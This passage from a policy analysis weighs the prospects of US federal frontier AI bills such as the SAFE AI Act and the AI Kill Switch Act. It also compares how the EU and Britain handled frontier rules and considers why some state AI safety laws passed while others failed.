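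The floor also creates a political problem. Obernolte and the White House both wanted a single national standard, and a bill that lets states add to it offers them much less. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. If he doesn't back the bill, she may lose Republican votes that her party needs in the Senate while gaining Democratic votes it hardly needs in the House.

In the Senate, 60 votes are normally required to end debate, so the 56 senators on the Democratic side would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The 2025 vote against the moratorium shows that such majorities exist for protecting state laws, but nobody has yet shown that they exist for imposing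 duties on developers.

Trump might accept narrower rules, such as the mandatory incident reports that his task force is considering and that OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. Democrats could also attach rules to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence package.

Delay would matter especially for the SAFE AI Act. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month Trump is due to leave office. His administration would write many of the rules that the next one would have to enforce.

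### The lame-duck session

The old Congress can still pass laws until early January. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill in time for a December floor vote. He and Trahan had split their original draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. That month 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Trahan is now rewriting the frontier bill, so a December vote on it looks very unlikely.

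Representative Ted Lieu is separately pushing his AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that it "can be done in a lame duck session", Broadband Breakfast reported. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu will have more influence from January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

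Stricter proposals are further behind. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, which includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Jayapal's charter plan does not yet define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Chip Security Act has the best chance of any AI measure of passing by January, but it concerns exports rather than model safety.

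### Europe and Britain

The European Union did pass a binding law, but only after a fight over the same issue. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties, and the compromise reserved the heaviest ones for the most powerful models. Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

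In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The European Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing only the high-risk duties, because the standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review reported that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. Most of them now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

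The rules for general-purpose models survived, probably because the Code of Practice was ready in time and because those rules apply to few companies, most of them American. The high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European businesses. Developers had also complied with the frontier duties for almost a year by then, while nobody had yet spent much on complying with the high-risk rules.

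In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority and repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July, but the government has not published a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A government update on AI in September 2026 listed no frontier bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law with a single regulator. Divided government therefore cannot fully explain why frontier laws fail, since no opposition party could have blocked this one.

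### Why some measures passed

Removing liability seems to help a bill become law, which fits the usual explanation that legislators will accept disclosure but not liability. SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed, and New York removed its ban on risky releases before the governor signed. But Utah's bill died even though it asked for little more than safety plans and incident reports. States can also enact more than disclosure, as Illinois did by requiring outside audits.

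Exempting small companies explains less about which bills became law. SB 53's revenue test weakened the complaint that it would crush start-ups, but Utah's bill had the same test. SB 1047 exempted models that were cheaper to train, yet opponents still argued that it would hurt start-ups that built on larger models.

Incidents have had more effect on what legislators propose than on what they pass. When Lieu and Moran announced their bill in July, they cited the Hugging Face breach and a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a shutdown requirement. More than four months later, Congress had passed no frontier AI law. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's law and the Illinois legislature's vote all came before the breach. Incidents may still have helped in California, where Newsom signed laws on AI auditors in October. Congress may also need more time, in which case 2027 will be a better test.

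Industry support helped SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed shortly before the final vote. But large parts of the industry also backed the moratorium, which got one vote in the Senate. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, but he signed it. According to Tam, the law's frontier provisions are narrow, mainly protecting whistleblowers and setting up internal channels for reporting risks, so the industry may have had less reason to fight them.

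A fifth explanation, which fits the American cases better, is that rules pass where a Democratic legislature has a governor willing to sign them. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut all had both, and their governors signed once they had the text they wanted. SB 1047 had the legislature but not the governor, and HB 286 was opposed by the White House, which has great influence over Utah's Republicans. About half a dozen cases are too few to prove this explanation, and it does not account for Britain. If the pattern holds, states are likely to act before Congress, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and the president cannot veto a state law.
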